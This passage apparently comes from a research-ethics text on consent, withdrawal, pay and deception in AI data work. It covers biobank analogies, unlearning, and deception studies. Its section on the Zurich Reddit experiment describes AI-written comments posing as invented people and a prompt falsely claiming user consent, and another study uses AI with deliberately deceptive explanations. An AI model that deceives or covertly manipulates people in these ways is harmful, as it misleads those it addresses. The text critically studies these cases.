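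### Specific, broad and renewed consent

For decades, biobanks have faced the problem of unknown later uses. A biobank stores tissue samples and health information for studies that nobody has yet planned, so its managers can't describe those studies to donors. They may use one donor's sample in dozens of projects a year. Bioethicists have proposed several forms of consent in response, and these apply fairly easily to the mock ward.

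| Form of consent | What the participant agrees to | In the mock ward |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study | A nurse approves this triage assistant, and the developer must ask again for any other product |
| Broad | Future studies within stated limits and under oversight | She approves any assistant for hospital staff, if a committee reviews each one |
| Blanket | Any future use | The developer may do as it likes |
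| Tiered | Categories that she selects | She allows clinical advice but not the monitoring of staff |
| Dynamic | Choices that she can revise online | She hears about new uses and changes her mind if she wants to |
| Meta-consent | A way of being asked, for each category | She wants a request for each commercial use, but approves all public research at once |

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) argue in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that further studies on a donated sample pose almost no physical risk to the donor. The main dangers are that her private information leaks, or that someone uses her sample for research she finds objectionable. Both depend more on how the biobank governs itself than on the details of a particular study. The paper concludes that a donor should judge the institution and its rules once, provided that there is strong ethics review and the biobank keeps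 in touch with her.

Asking people to consent again for each study sounds more respectful, but they tire of requests and may start to approve them without reading. Dynamic consent reduces the work by using an online platform, but a working group on brain organoids (small lumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells) declined to recommend it widely. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* reports that the group worried about cost and disruption, and predicted that researchers would avoid cell lines whose donors could change their consent. AI developers would presumably also prefer datasets whose contributors could not change their consent.

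The best argument for renewing consent is that people change. In *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025) imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank permanent access to her health records. Years later, those records document mental illness or domestic violence, and she has probably forgotten that she gave permission. They propose that access to future records should expire after a fixed period, such as five years, unless she renews it, though the biobank would keep what it already had.

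Neither the Common Rule in the United States nor European data protection law sets a general limit on how long a permission may last. Under the Common Rule, broad consent for identifiable information must state a period of use, but that period can be indefinite. Researchers in the United States can also remove identifying details from health records and then use them without telling anyone. European law is stricter about scope, and does not allow broad consent to cover health research of any unspecified kind.

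Biobank donors have also discovered uses they did not expect. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobanking guidelines, describes broad consent as still the international default. It also cites the controversy of 2024 and 2025 over UK Biobank data reaching embryo-screening research and work close to the insurance industry. Donors had heard mostly about treating disease. The wording of the consent form may have covered those uses, but that would not have reassured a donor who felt misled about its intent.

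A compromise for the mock ward would be a broad permission with a few firm exclusions. The nurses could allow the developer to improve clinical assistants but forbid it to assess individual staff or copy anyone's voice, and they could receive notice of each new product. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a similar arrangement for medical data, called "dynamic broad consent". Patients would give a general permission and hear regularly about finished and planned studies that use their data. They could withdraw consent entirely or only for particular studies.

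### Where the biobank comparison fails

A donor who gives broad consent can't inspect each future study, so she has to trust the institution. To decide whether to trust it, she needs to know which institution it is. When recruiters ask a performer for broad permission without naming their client, she can't look up the company's rules, owners or past conduct.

A biobank can also have a committee review each new study before it uses a stored sample. Developers could do the same with stored recordings, but training moves the information into a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything, from writing bedtime stories to drafting insurance refusals. No committee will review every conversation, so the review has to take place before training and consider a very wide range of uses.

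The possible harms also differ from those of donating tissue. A performer's recordings might help to produce a system that competes with her for work, a risk that tissue donors do not face. The privacy risk depends on what is recorded. A leak of thirty nurses' rankings would probably embarrass nobody, but a leak of their voices during a staged emergency could be serious. Consent forms for judgement data should therefore include more about the intended product than a biobank's would and, in some cases, less about privacy.

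People who gave permission to publish something might not have accepted its use in AI had they foreseen it. Zhou, Hossain and Sharma describe LibriSpeech, a large collection of speech that researchers derived from audiobooks on LibriVox and similar public-domain platforms. Volunteers had recorded the books in a spirit of open access. The recordings supported early advances in speech recognition, and companies later used such contributions in commercial AI, often without consent or credit. The fact that anyone may reuse public-domain work is a good legal defence of this, but a weaker ethical one when volunteers read novels aloud before cheap voice cloning existed, because a voice can identify the speaker in a way that the novel's text can't.

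### Withdrawal after training

Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, research ethics has recognised a right to leave a study. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) argue in *The evolution of withdrawal* that, even in biobanks, wide sharing and reuse of data limit what leaving can achieve. One example is the AWI-Gen study of heart and metabolic disease in Africa. *Genomic and environmental risk factors for cardiometabolic diseases in Africa* explains that a participant who withdrew could have her specimens destroyed and prevent further data from being generated, but the researchers could not remove data they had already sent to an international repository.

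Training makes withdrawal even harder. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program gives the model some examples, measures its error, shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this with other examples. The finished model contains no record of which participant's data moved which weights, and deleting a participant's file afterwards leaves the weights unchanged.

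If a participant withdraws after training, the developer can't remove her contribution just by reversing the step it caused, because later steps depended on it. Suppose a model has only one weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards that example's value. The first participant supplies 10, so the weight moves to 5. The second supplies 20, so it moves to 12.5. If the first participant withdraws, subtracting the 5 she added gives 7.5, but training on the second example alone would have given 10. The results differ because the first example changed the point from which the second one started. In a real model, a great many later steps depend on each early one.

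The vote on replies A and B is an unusually simple case, because the developer can recalculate the reward gap from the count. If one of the 24 nurses who preferred A withdraws, the split becomes 23 to 6 and the gap falls from 1.386 to 1.344. If one of the six who preferred B withdraws, the split becomes 24 to 5 and the gap rises to 1.569, a change about four times as large. With a reward model trained on thousands of different pairs, there is no such count for the developer to correct. Even if the developer retrains the reward model, this doesn't change the assistant already trained with the old one, or any later model trained on that assistant's replies.

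Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove a record's influence from a trained model. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the record, but this is expensive. A developer can instead divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each part, and combine their answers. If a participant withdraws a record, the developer then has to retrain only the model that used it. The developer has to choose this design before training, and the separate models may perform worse because each learns from less data.

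Other methods adjust the finished model to approximate the result of retraining. The developer can then test whether the model still repeats a participant's words or shows signs of having been trained on her recording. Passing these tests is useful evidence about privacy, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves as it would if she had never taken part. Judgements are especially hard to test for because participants may share them. A developer can check the output for a nurse's name, but her habit of treating chest pain first may be one that the other 29 nurses share. Unlearning also doesn't affect copies of the model that other people already hold.

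An honest consent form would therefore give a deadline for withdrawal. Until that date, the developer can remove a participant's recordings before it trains any model. Afterwards, it can delete the files and exclude them from future training, but it can't promise to remove their influence from existing models. Handshake AI's 2025 policy lets people request deletion of their personal data but doesn't mention trained models, so a reader could easily expect deletion to achieve more than it would.

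A contract can provide a remedy without unlearning by restricting use of the whole model. Under the SAG-AFTRA form, if the company sells its model, the performers' permission lapses until the buyer accepts the terms. This protects the performers from a new owner, but each of them remains committed for as long as the original company uses the model.

### Coercion, inducement and exploitation

Coercion requires a threat. The Belmont Report distinguishes it from undue influence, in which someone obtains agreement through an excessive or improper reward. A hospital manager coerces nurses if she hints that those who avoid the mock ward will get worse shifts. Critics often describe paid data work as coercive, but Handshake does not coerce a performer by offering her $74 an hour, because refusing leaves her no worse off than before.

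Poverty complicates consent, but it does not turn the offer into a threat. Priyadarshini (2026), in *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models*, reports that writers, editors and executives are taking such work to make ends meet, despite unstable pay. A performer who needs the money may have no acceptable alternative, but withdrawing the offer would only remove one more source of income. The charge of coercion is more plausible if the developer helped to cause her lack of work. It would still have to be shown that the developer did so wrongfully, since competition often reduces people's incomes without coercing them.

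Conditions can also worsen after someone agrees. According to Field, starting pay on these projects often falls soon after a participant joins, and workers compete for tasks that may disappear at any time. If a recruiter advertises a rate that it expects to cut, its main fault is failing to disclose this. The participant may have turned down other work because of that rate, and she is now less free to leave than when she accepted.

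Undue inducement is a different problem, in which a large payment leads someone to ignore a risk she would otherwise take seriously. High pay alone does not amount to undue inducement. A psychiatrist who accepts $350 an hour to write invented cases at her desk may simply have a good job. A nurse who hides a history of trauma to qualify for a well-paid ward exercise would be a better example, because the money has led her to conceal a reason for not taking part.

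Some people think independent review removes most of the worry that payment will tempt people into unreasonable risks, because a board will already have rejected studies that carry them. This argument is fairly persuasive for reviewed research, although a study that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone who hides a medical condition. It is less persuasive for commercial data work, where often nobody independent has examined the risks.

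Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when both sides benefit. Suppose an hour of a performer's improvisation is worth $1,000 to a developer, and she would do it for as little as $50. If she receives $74, she gains $24 and the developer gains $926. She is better off, competent and perhaps fully informed, but the division may still be unfair. Some philosophers would compare her pay with what she would earn in a competitive market, while others would ask whether she received a reasonable share of the benefit. These tests can give different results, particularly when many performers need work and few companies are hiring.

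Raising pay makes exploitation less likely, but it can also be an undue inducement to ignore danger. Lowering pay to protect people's judgement would leave them with the same risk and less money. In most data work, it is better to reduce the risk first and then pay well.

It is hard to say whether improvisers receive an unfair share, because outsiders don't know what the recordings are worth. Handshake's chief executive claims that it passes on most of its AI revenue to experts, but even if it does, that would not show how much the developer gains. The union form sets a minimum of $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour, so a three-hour session would cost at least $1,155, compared with $222 at Handshake's rate. The jobs differ, however, and a high minimum may also mean that fewer performers get hired.

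### Training one's own replacement

Many professionals who do this work worry that they are helping to make themselves unnecessary. A worker who agreed to do it may still have a complaint. Her agreement may show only that accepting was better than refusing, given that her refusal would have changed very little.

Suppose a developer needs recordings from 100 of the 1,000 performers in a small trade and offers $5,000 to each. Once the system exists, every performer will lose $20,000 in future earnings, whether or not she contributed. If a performer refuses, the developer will recruit someone else, and she will still lose the full $20,000. Accepting reduces her loss to $15,000, so it is the sensible choice for her. But the developer pays only $500,000 in total, while the performers together lose $20 million in earnings.

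In this example, the developer benefits because the performers decide one at a time and cannot easily refuse together, though it has not lied to or threatened anyone. The strongest argument that it wrongs those who agree is that it uses their lack of bargaining power to pay them a small fraction of what the change costs them. The other 900 performers have a separate grievance, since they never consented and received nothing.

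The reply is that the worker is still $5,000 better off than if she had refused. A ban on the work would take that money away, and it wouldn't save her trade if another group would supply the recordings. No one has a right to permanent demand for their skills, either. Streaming services didn't owe video shop clerks a veto over streaming, and patients or customers may gain more from a new system than the workers it competes with lose.

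The workers CBS News interviewed offer further reasons. Robin Palmer, a screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write, knows colleagues may compare this to crossing a picket line, but she thinks AI will advance anyway and would rather good writers trained it. Brett Brosseit, a lawyer, expects the experience to help him adapt. Mike Prokop, an anesthesiologist, doubts that AI will make his field obsolete, because a person still has to insert a breathing tube. These people chose the work and have reason to defend it, but their arguments deserve an answer.

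Prokop's point counts against the prediction that AI will replace workers, and he may be right about his own field. It offers a screenwriter much less reassurance, because a model can produce a script without doing physical work. Palmer believes the technology will arrive with or without her. That gives her a reason to take part, but it also leaves her with little bargaining power, which makes low pay possible. Brosseit benefits if the experience transfers to other work, though a confidentiality agreement could limit what he can tell his next employer about it.

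On balance, the reply rebuts the claim that accepting leaves each worker worse off, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair, and it leaves out the colleagues who had no say. Collective bargaining addresses both problems more directly than a longer consent form would. Under the union's voice agreement, contributors share at least 3.6 percent of the model's gross revenue, in proportion to their hours of audio. If that revenue were $1 million, they would divide at least $36,000, and someone who supplied two of the 100 hours would receive at least $720. That would not replace a lost career, but contributors would earn more if the model succeeded, and the union can inspect the company's books to check the payments.

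## Deception about the setting, the partner or the purpose

Some studies would fail if participants knew everything about them. A researcher testing whether an AI system can mislead people can't tell them in advance which of its statements are false. People who know that a person is writing a chatbot's replies will probably talk to it differently. Researchers therefore sometimes deceive participants by giving them false beliefs about the study. This is a problem for consent, because the study participants agree to is different from the one they take part in.

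### What a participant may be wrong about

A participant may not know that the situation is staged. Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, describes an experiment in which a member of the research team deliberately dropped some papers in a shopping centre, and the researchers counted how many strangers stopped to help. The strangers thought it was an accident and did not know they were in a study.

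A participant may instead be wrong about her partner. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person types replies that the participant believes come from software. Designers do this to learn how people would use a system before building it. The participant may tell the supposed software things she would never tell a stranger. Software also sometimes passes for a person, and the participant feels sympathy for someone who does not exist.

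Deception about purpose misleads participants about what their data are for. Wilson mentions a study whose participants thought they were helping with a review of general health, when the researchers were interested only in how much they drank. A nurse has the same kind of false belief if she thinks "training" on her consent form means training nurses, when it means training AI.

A false belief about the setting, the partner or the purpose can come from a lie or from silence. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, found that psychologists and economists broadly agree that deliberately giving false information is deception and that withholding the hypothesis is not. They found no agreement about silence that exploits what participants take for granted. For example, most people assume that an experiment has not started until someone says so. A researcher who begins observing them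 in the waiting room has said nothing false, but she has deceived them if deception means causing a false belief.

Wilson defines deception as communicating in a way that can reasonably be expected to produce a false belief. Role-play that everyone has agreed to therefore deceives nobody in itself, however realistic it is. An actor groaning in the mock ward does not make the nurses believe he is ill, because they know he is an actor. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, makes a similar point about the Turing test, in which a participant tries to tell whether her partner is a human or a computer. The researcher should reveal the answer afterwards, but need not do so beforehand, since the participant already knows it could be either.

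| False belief about | Fiction agreed to | Silence | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The setting | Nurses know that the patients are actors | The developer starts recording during the coffee break without mentioning it | The developer presents the mock ward as a real one |
| The partner | Nurses know that a person or a program may be answering them | Nobody mentions the person typing the assistant's replies | The developer says that software writes the replies |
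| The purpose | Nurses agree to learn the purpose at the end | Nobody mentions the commercial assistant | The developer says that only students will use the recordings |

By the same reasoning, a recruiter that openly refuses to name its client has not deceived performers about who the client is, although it may still have told them too little for informed consent. It would deceive them if it let them believe they were helping a university when the client was a weapons company.

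### Two studies that misled their raters

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, led from the MIT Media Lab, on whether AI can persuade people to believe false statements. Each of 1,192 participants rated how true 20 statements seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Some rated news headlines and others trivia. After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason.

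About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive feedback labelled it true and gave details of a nationwide bus tour as support. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a false verdict without an explanation did.

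At the start, the researchers told participants that this was an MIT research project, that the data were anonymous, and that the questions would be about their attitudes towards information and AI systems. The notice, as Danry and colleagues quote it, contains no warning of false feedback. At the end, participants learned that AI had generated all the feedback and that some of it "was simply deceptive". The deception was about the partner, since most people would assume that an AI helper in a university study was at least meant to be accurate.

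In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) told participants an outright lie. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies, as people ordinarily do to produce data for a reward model, and gave written reasons for half of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for reasons showed the reply the participant had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

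Wu presented the task as a routine evaluation of AI responses, which partly misled participants about its purpose. But the main deception was about what they themselves had chosen a few seconds earlier, which does not fit neatly under setting, partner or purpose. This is a rather personal thing to lie to someone about, even when the choice is trivial.

After the task, Wu explained to participants in writing what the swaps were and why they were necessary, and let them withdraw their data. Participants saw this explanation before their completion code and were paid whether or not they withdrew. In the ethics statement, Wu describes the risk as minimal and says that participants consented through the recruitment platform's standard process, but does not mention a review board.

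### Agreeing in advance to be misled

MIT's ethics committee classified the study by Danry and colleagues as exempt from most of the Common Rule, under the category for "benign behavioral interventions". According to eCFR, this exemption covers only adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of their answers. The task must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect or, as far as the investigator can tell, to offend or embarrass anyone. Examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room.

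If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the research, the study is exempt only if it also meets a further condition. Each participant must have agreed to take part after being told that she would be unaware of, or misled about, those matters. She isn't told what the deception is, but she can refuse to take part.

The advisory committee SACHRP illustrated the condition with examples in guidance that HHS (2017) published. In one, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal. The researchers randomly vary whether the bill suggests a tip, and customers are told only that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study at the end. The committee considered this study exempt.

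In another example, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team poses as a prospective date and rejects them. The students know and agree that the researchers are withholding something. The committee still refused the exemption, because many students would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, both by the rejection and on learning the truth. The exemption requires participants to agree in advance, but their agreement does not make a hurtful deception benign.

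It is hard to say whether the MIT study met the condition. On a narrow reading, participants knew they were in research on information and AI, and the false feedback misled them about headlines, not about the research. This reading is supported by one of the committee's own examples, in which students try to solve a word puzzle that secretly has no solution. The committee accepts that study as exempt without mentioning any warning. On a broader reading, participants are wrong about the purpose if they think they have an AI helper when the researchers are testing whether it can fool them. The broader reading seems closer to the point of the rule, but the paper may not quote everything participants read. According to the quoted notice, anyone under 18 should also get a parent's consent, although the exemption covers only adults.

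Researchers may be able to warn participants about deception without ruining the experiment. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed eight studies in which participants had some foreknowledge of deception or of the study's purpose. Participants who were told only that some deception might occur generally behaved like those who were told nothing. Behaviour changed when participants received a detailed tip-off or learned that deception would definitely happen. Danry and colleagues could therefore probably have said that they would withhold or misrepresent some aspects of the study until the end. Warning participants that the AI would give false answers might have ruined the experiment, because they could then have ignored the AI.

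Research that does not qualify for the exemption can still go ahead if a review board approves it, but boards usually want investigators to justify the deception. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* also requires them to show that the alternatives are inadequate and to debrief participants under a plan the board has approved.

### What debriefing can repair

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers concealed and why. Federal rules give researchers some discretion. In its guidance on the exemption, the committee says only that they should consider debriefing "as appropriate". A good debriefing should correct the participant's false beliefs and give her a real choice about her data.

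The statement that Danry and colleagues quote is weak on the first count because it tells participants that some of the feedback was deceptive but not which feedback. Someone who had accepted the story about the bus tour could finish the study still believing it. In the experiment, such explanations changed what people believed, which is a good reason to correct each one. The researchers could have shown each participant their 20 statements again with the right answers.

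Wu's debriefing let participants withdraw, and none of the 50 did. This is mildly reassuring, but with a sample this small, the true withdrawal rate could still be as high as about 6%. The participants had also finished the work and wanted their completion code, so carrying on was the easiest option.

The timing of the debriefing matters more when the data will train a model, because withdrawal can't undo a participant's influence once training has begun. Researchers may want to wait until the last session, which could be months after the first, because people who have heard the truth may tell others who have yet to take part. Researchers who wait should keep all the data out of training until everyone has been debriefed and had some time to respond. Anonymous collection makes withdrawal harder, because participants who can't be linked to their answers may be able to withdraw them only before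 closing the page.

Deceiving participants can also make the data misleading. A participant in Wu's study might defend in writing the reply she had rejected. Anyone who later trained a model on that text without knowing about the swap would be teaching it reasons for a preference she never expressed. The researcher's duty to disclose the deception therefore extends to people who reuse the data.

### The argument from counterfactual consent

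Debriefing comes too late to obtain consent, so defenders of deception need another reason why it can be acceptable. A popular view is that deceiving someone is permissible if she would have agreed anyway. Wilson develops this idea with the concept of counterfactual consent, which a person gives if she actually consents and no fact unknown to her would have made her refuse.

He imagines a colleague asking to put a photograph of him "on the website". He agrees, thinking of the department's site, but the colleague means an unrelated one. He has not given informed consent, because he was wrong about something important. But if he would have been just as happy with the other site, he has given counterfactual consent.

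For research, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Deception in research is seriously objectionable mainly when it gets people to take part in something they would have refused had they known the truth.
2. If a participant would have agreed anyway, the deception did not affect whether she took part.
3. Deceiving her is therefore not, in itself, a strong objection to the study.
4. Researchers can gather evidence about whether people would agree, for example by describing the whole study to similar people, or by asking earlier participants.
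5. If the evidence is good and there is no other serious objection, the study may go ahead.

Wilson distinguishes between counterfactual-defeating deception, where the truth would have led the person to refuse, and counterfactual-compatible deception, where it would not. He regards the compatible kind as acceptable on the face of it, though a study that uses it may still be wrong because it is dangerous or because nobody actually consented. He asks for a stronger justification for the defeating kind, but allows that large enough benefits could in theory provide one.

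The distinction gives sensible results in clear cases. People in a drug trial who know that they may receive a placebo have accepted that they may be wrong about what they are taking, so the deception is compatible with their consent. In another of Wilson's examples, researchers promise to stop observing people when they leave the laboratory, then follow them home and watch through the window, which hardly anyone would agree to. He also imagines a researcher who lies about the topic of a study to recruit someone who would help only with cancer research. A recruiter does the same thing by telling a pacifist that her recordings are for a hospital when they are for an army.

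It also improves on two simpler rules that Wilson discusses. One permits deception about a study's goals but not about its existence, but the cancer research case shows that lies about goals can be just as bad. The other requires people to agree in advance to being deceived, which would rule out every study whose subjects do not know they are in one, including the harmless study with the dropped papers. It is debatable whether this is a fault. The American exemption also excludes such studies, and a researcher who wants to study strangers without asking them can fairly be expected to persuade a review board first.

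### Where the argument is weak

Many people would reject the first premise. A friend who would gladly have lent you her car can still object if you take it without asking, because the decision was hers. For the same reason, some critics of deception think that lying violates a participant's rights whatever she would have decided. Wilson can reply that his test deals only with the deception, and that the lack of actual consent is a separate objection. But the test is then much less useful for studies in which nobody consented, because the lack of consent is usually the main objection to them.

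Researchers who deceive a participant also conceal from her that they plan to mislead her. She might happily join an open study of AI errors but refuse to be fooled about them. If researchers ask whether she would have agreed "had she known", they should describe the planned lie as well as the topic. A survey that omits the lie will make too many deceptions look compatible with what participants would agree to.

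Even a well-worded survey is limited evidence, because it asks people to imagine their reactions. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) describes an experiment that compared people who took part in mildly deceptive research with others who only imagined doing so. Those who took part were generally more tolerant of the deception, which suggests that people surveyed might object to a study that participants would have accepted. Asking participants afterwards could instead overstate how acceptable the deception was. Milgram reported that 83.7% of the people in his obedience experiments were glad to have taken part, but they had already done it, and people who have just learned that a researcher lied to them may not answer that researcher candidly.

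Averages also obscure how strongly some people object to deception. In one survey that Ortmann and Hertwig discuss, students who had been deceived rated their experience of research more highly than those who had not. Yet 20% of all the students surveyed said an experiment had made them feel something like humiliation, great anger or a sense of having been very wrongly deceived. If 95% of people would have accepted the false feedback in the MIT study, about 60 of its 1,192 participants would still have refused. Wilson suggests letting such people withdraw their data, but this helps only if they learn of the deception before anyone uses the data.

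A participant's willingness may also reflect her circumstances. Someone who badly needs the money might have agreed even if she had known the truth, in which case the test would permit almost any lie about the client. Because the test would allow more deception of poorer participants, it should not replace the requirement to inform people, particularly in paid work.

Despite these problems, the distinction helps identify the deception that needs the most justification. If researchers conceal a fact because they expect people to refuse on learning it, the deception is probably counterfactual-defeating. Wu's swaps seem different, because the experiment would have been impossible without hiding them, and most raters would probably have agreed to a short, paid task that included them.

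### Suspicion as a cost to other researchers

Another argument against deception is that people who learn that researchers lie may stop believing researchers who tell the truth. This applies even if the participants would have agreed to be deceived. The psychologist Herbert Kelman warned of this in 1967, and experimental economists effectively prohibit deception partly for this reason. Psychologists have been more permissive. Hertwig and Ortmann counted 63 studies that used deception among the 117 published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2002.

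They also examined whether suspicion changes results. In 14 studies of conformity, the tendency to go along with a group, researchers had compared participants who suspected deception with those who did not. Suspicious participants conformed less in ten studies, and the difference was usually medium or large. The other four found no significant difference. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the resistance, since independent-minded people may be quicker both to doubt a researcher and to defy a group. The studies of detailed tip-offs are better evidence of cause because the researchers created the suspicion themselves.

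Suspicion of deception can also be dangerous. During one mock jury study, a participant had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five others later said they had wondered whether it was real, and two looked for hidden observers while helping. The first person to help had never taken a psychology course. People might hesitate in the same way if a nurse collapsed in the mock ward, so the organisers would need an agreed signal for a real emergency.

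Ortmann and Hertwig found that being deceived makes people suspicious, but they found little evidence that merely hearing about deception has the same effect. This would limit the harm if each person took part in only one study, but online raters may take part in many. Danry and colleagues and Wu both recruited through Prolific, so the same worker could meet a lying AI helper in one study and swapped answers in the next. If a third researcher then honestly asked her to choose the better reply, she might look for a trick instead.

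Most research on how deception affects participants' trust dates from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, long before online rating, so it can't support a numerical estimate for AI work. But researchers have too little incentive to avoid deception, because they get the whole benefit of a cleaner experiment while the loss of trust is spread across everyone who uses the same participants. Review boards may miss this problem because they usually look at one study at a time. A recruitment platform is better placed to limit how many deceptive studies each person joins.

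### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted over 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum, which had more than 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content, and neither its members nor its volunteer moderators knew about the experiment.

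The comments came from dozens of accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Trott quotes the researchers' instructions to the language model, which prohibited lying about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona" with past experiences, even though inventing past experiences is lying about facts. In at least one version of the experiment, the model also tailored its arguments to the person it was answering. A separate prompt asked a model to infer users' personal characteristics from their earlier posts, and falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

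The members therefore did not know that there was a study, that their partner was a program, or that the conversation was meant to measure how easily they could be persuaded. Even if the Common Rule had applied, the American exemption could not have covered such research, because none of them had agreed to anything beforehand.

The researchers told the moderators after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the members in late April 2025. The researchers said disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the "high societal importance" of the topic justified it. They also said that people had reviewed the comments for harmful content and that the bot had done little harm. Trott points out that their written plan allowed this review to happen shortly after a comment was posted, when someone might already have read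 it.

This defence has some merit. Dishonest groups can use the same technology without asking anyone, and people who know they are in an experiment may be harder to persuade. Members of this forum had also invited strangers to change their minds. The AI comments were reportedly three to six times as successful as human ones at changing minds, which would be important if correct.

Trott replies that the researchers can't treat covert AI persuasion as a serious danger and then assume that their own use of it was harmless. They could consistently hold both views, since 1,700 comments could do little damage even if millions would do a lot. But Trott also identifies a more specific harm. The forum depends on members believing they are arguing with real people in good faith, and the experiment gave them reason to doubt it. He accepts that a realistic version with informed consent would be very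 difficult, but he thinks the researchers should have shown in detail why the experiment's benefits outweighed the harm instead of asserting that they did.

In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers may sometimes do without consent if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them opt out. Hurst thought that the fake trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, although she admitted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen it. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers would ask a school before studying its pupils.

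The moderators said they would have refused. This does not establish what each member would have decided, but together with the ban on undisclosed AI content, it is fairly strong evidence that many members would also have refused if they had known the truth. Even if most members would have been content, none of them had consented. The researchers could have recruited volunteers for online debates and warned them that some aspects of the study would be misrepresented. The debates would have been less natural, but the evidence on general warnings suggests that the loss might have been smaller than the researchers feared.

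According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, its ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but this advice was not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and began legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study but issued a warning to the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The committee said it would review such research more strictly and consult online communities before future experiments. The researchers decided not to publish, so the findings that were supposed to justify the deception reached the public mainly through press reports of a draft.

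## Distress in simulated settings, and when the risk is justified

People can suffer in a simulated setting even when nobody has deceived them. A nurse in the mock ward knows that her patient is an actor, but her heart may still race when he stops responding. If she makes the wrong decision, she may go home wondering whether she would have harmed a real patient. Telling her the truth beforehand doesn't prevent these reactions, because they don't depend on a false belief.

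### How an unreal situation can do harm

Stress during the task is the most obvious harm, and usually the shortest. Participants' distress about their own conduct can last longer. Someone who agrees to hurt an imaginary victim has still learned something about herself, and finding out in a debriefing that nobody was hurt doesn't change the fact that she agreed.

Other harms build up over weeks. Someone who tests a model for abusive content may read hundreds of descriptions of violence, which can upset her even though a model invented them. A confidentiality agreement may stop her from telling her family why she is upset. If she also has to play a role, such as a racist or a stranger's devoted girlfriend, she spends hours expressing beliefs and feelings she does not have, and may find it hard to stop when the shift ends.

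Ethics boards judge such harms partly against a threshold called minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk if the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Some minimal-risk studies qualify for a quicker review. Boards can approve riskier studies, but they generally can't waive informed consent for them.

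The definition works well for a blood test but less well for a role-play. One problem is deciding whose daily life to use. Experienced nurses have seen patients die, so a staged death might count as ordinary for them but not for students. But if the standard depended on each person's own life, researchers could expose people to more distress just because they already experienced a lot of it. Using the daily life of an ordinary healthy person as the standard for everyone avoids this. It still doesn't account for harms that have no equivalent in daily life or routine examinations, such as discovering that one would obey an order to hurt someone.

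Repetition can also make a small risk much larger. Suppose that one session of reading violent text has a one in 1,000 chance of causing lasting distress. A board might well call that minimal. But if the sessions are independent, someone who does 200 of them has about an 18% chance of lasting distress (1 − 0.999^200). Real sessions are unlikely to be independent, since people may get used to the material or be worn down by it. A board that considers one session at a time will miss either effect.

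### Obedience with a real victim and with a virtual one

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in the 1960s are a famous case of people learning something unwelcome about themselves. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) summarises the design. A volunteer played a teacher and gave a learner electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test, increasing the voltage as the test went on. The shocks were fake and the learner worked for Milgram. In one version, 65% of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the learner's screams. Almost all participants showed signs of distress, and many carried on even though they said they feared for the learner.

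Slater and colleagues repeated the procedure without the deception. Their 34 participants were staff and students at University College London. They knew that the learner was a computer-generated woman and that nobody would receive a shock. Each participant sat in a small room with images projected on its walls and floor, read word tests aloud, and pressed a button whenever the learner failed to give the right answer.

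For 23 participants, the learner stayed in view and protested more and more strongly. At one point she shouted that she wanted the experiment to stop, and near the end her head slumped forward and she no longer responded. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start, then received her answers as text, with no protests.

| | Learner seen and heard | Learner hidden, answers in text |
|---|---|---|
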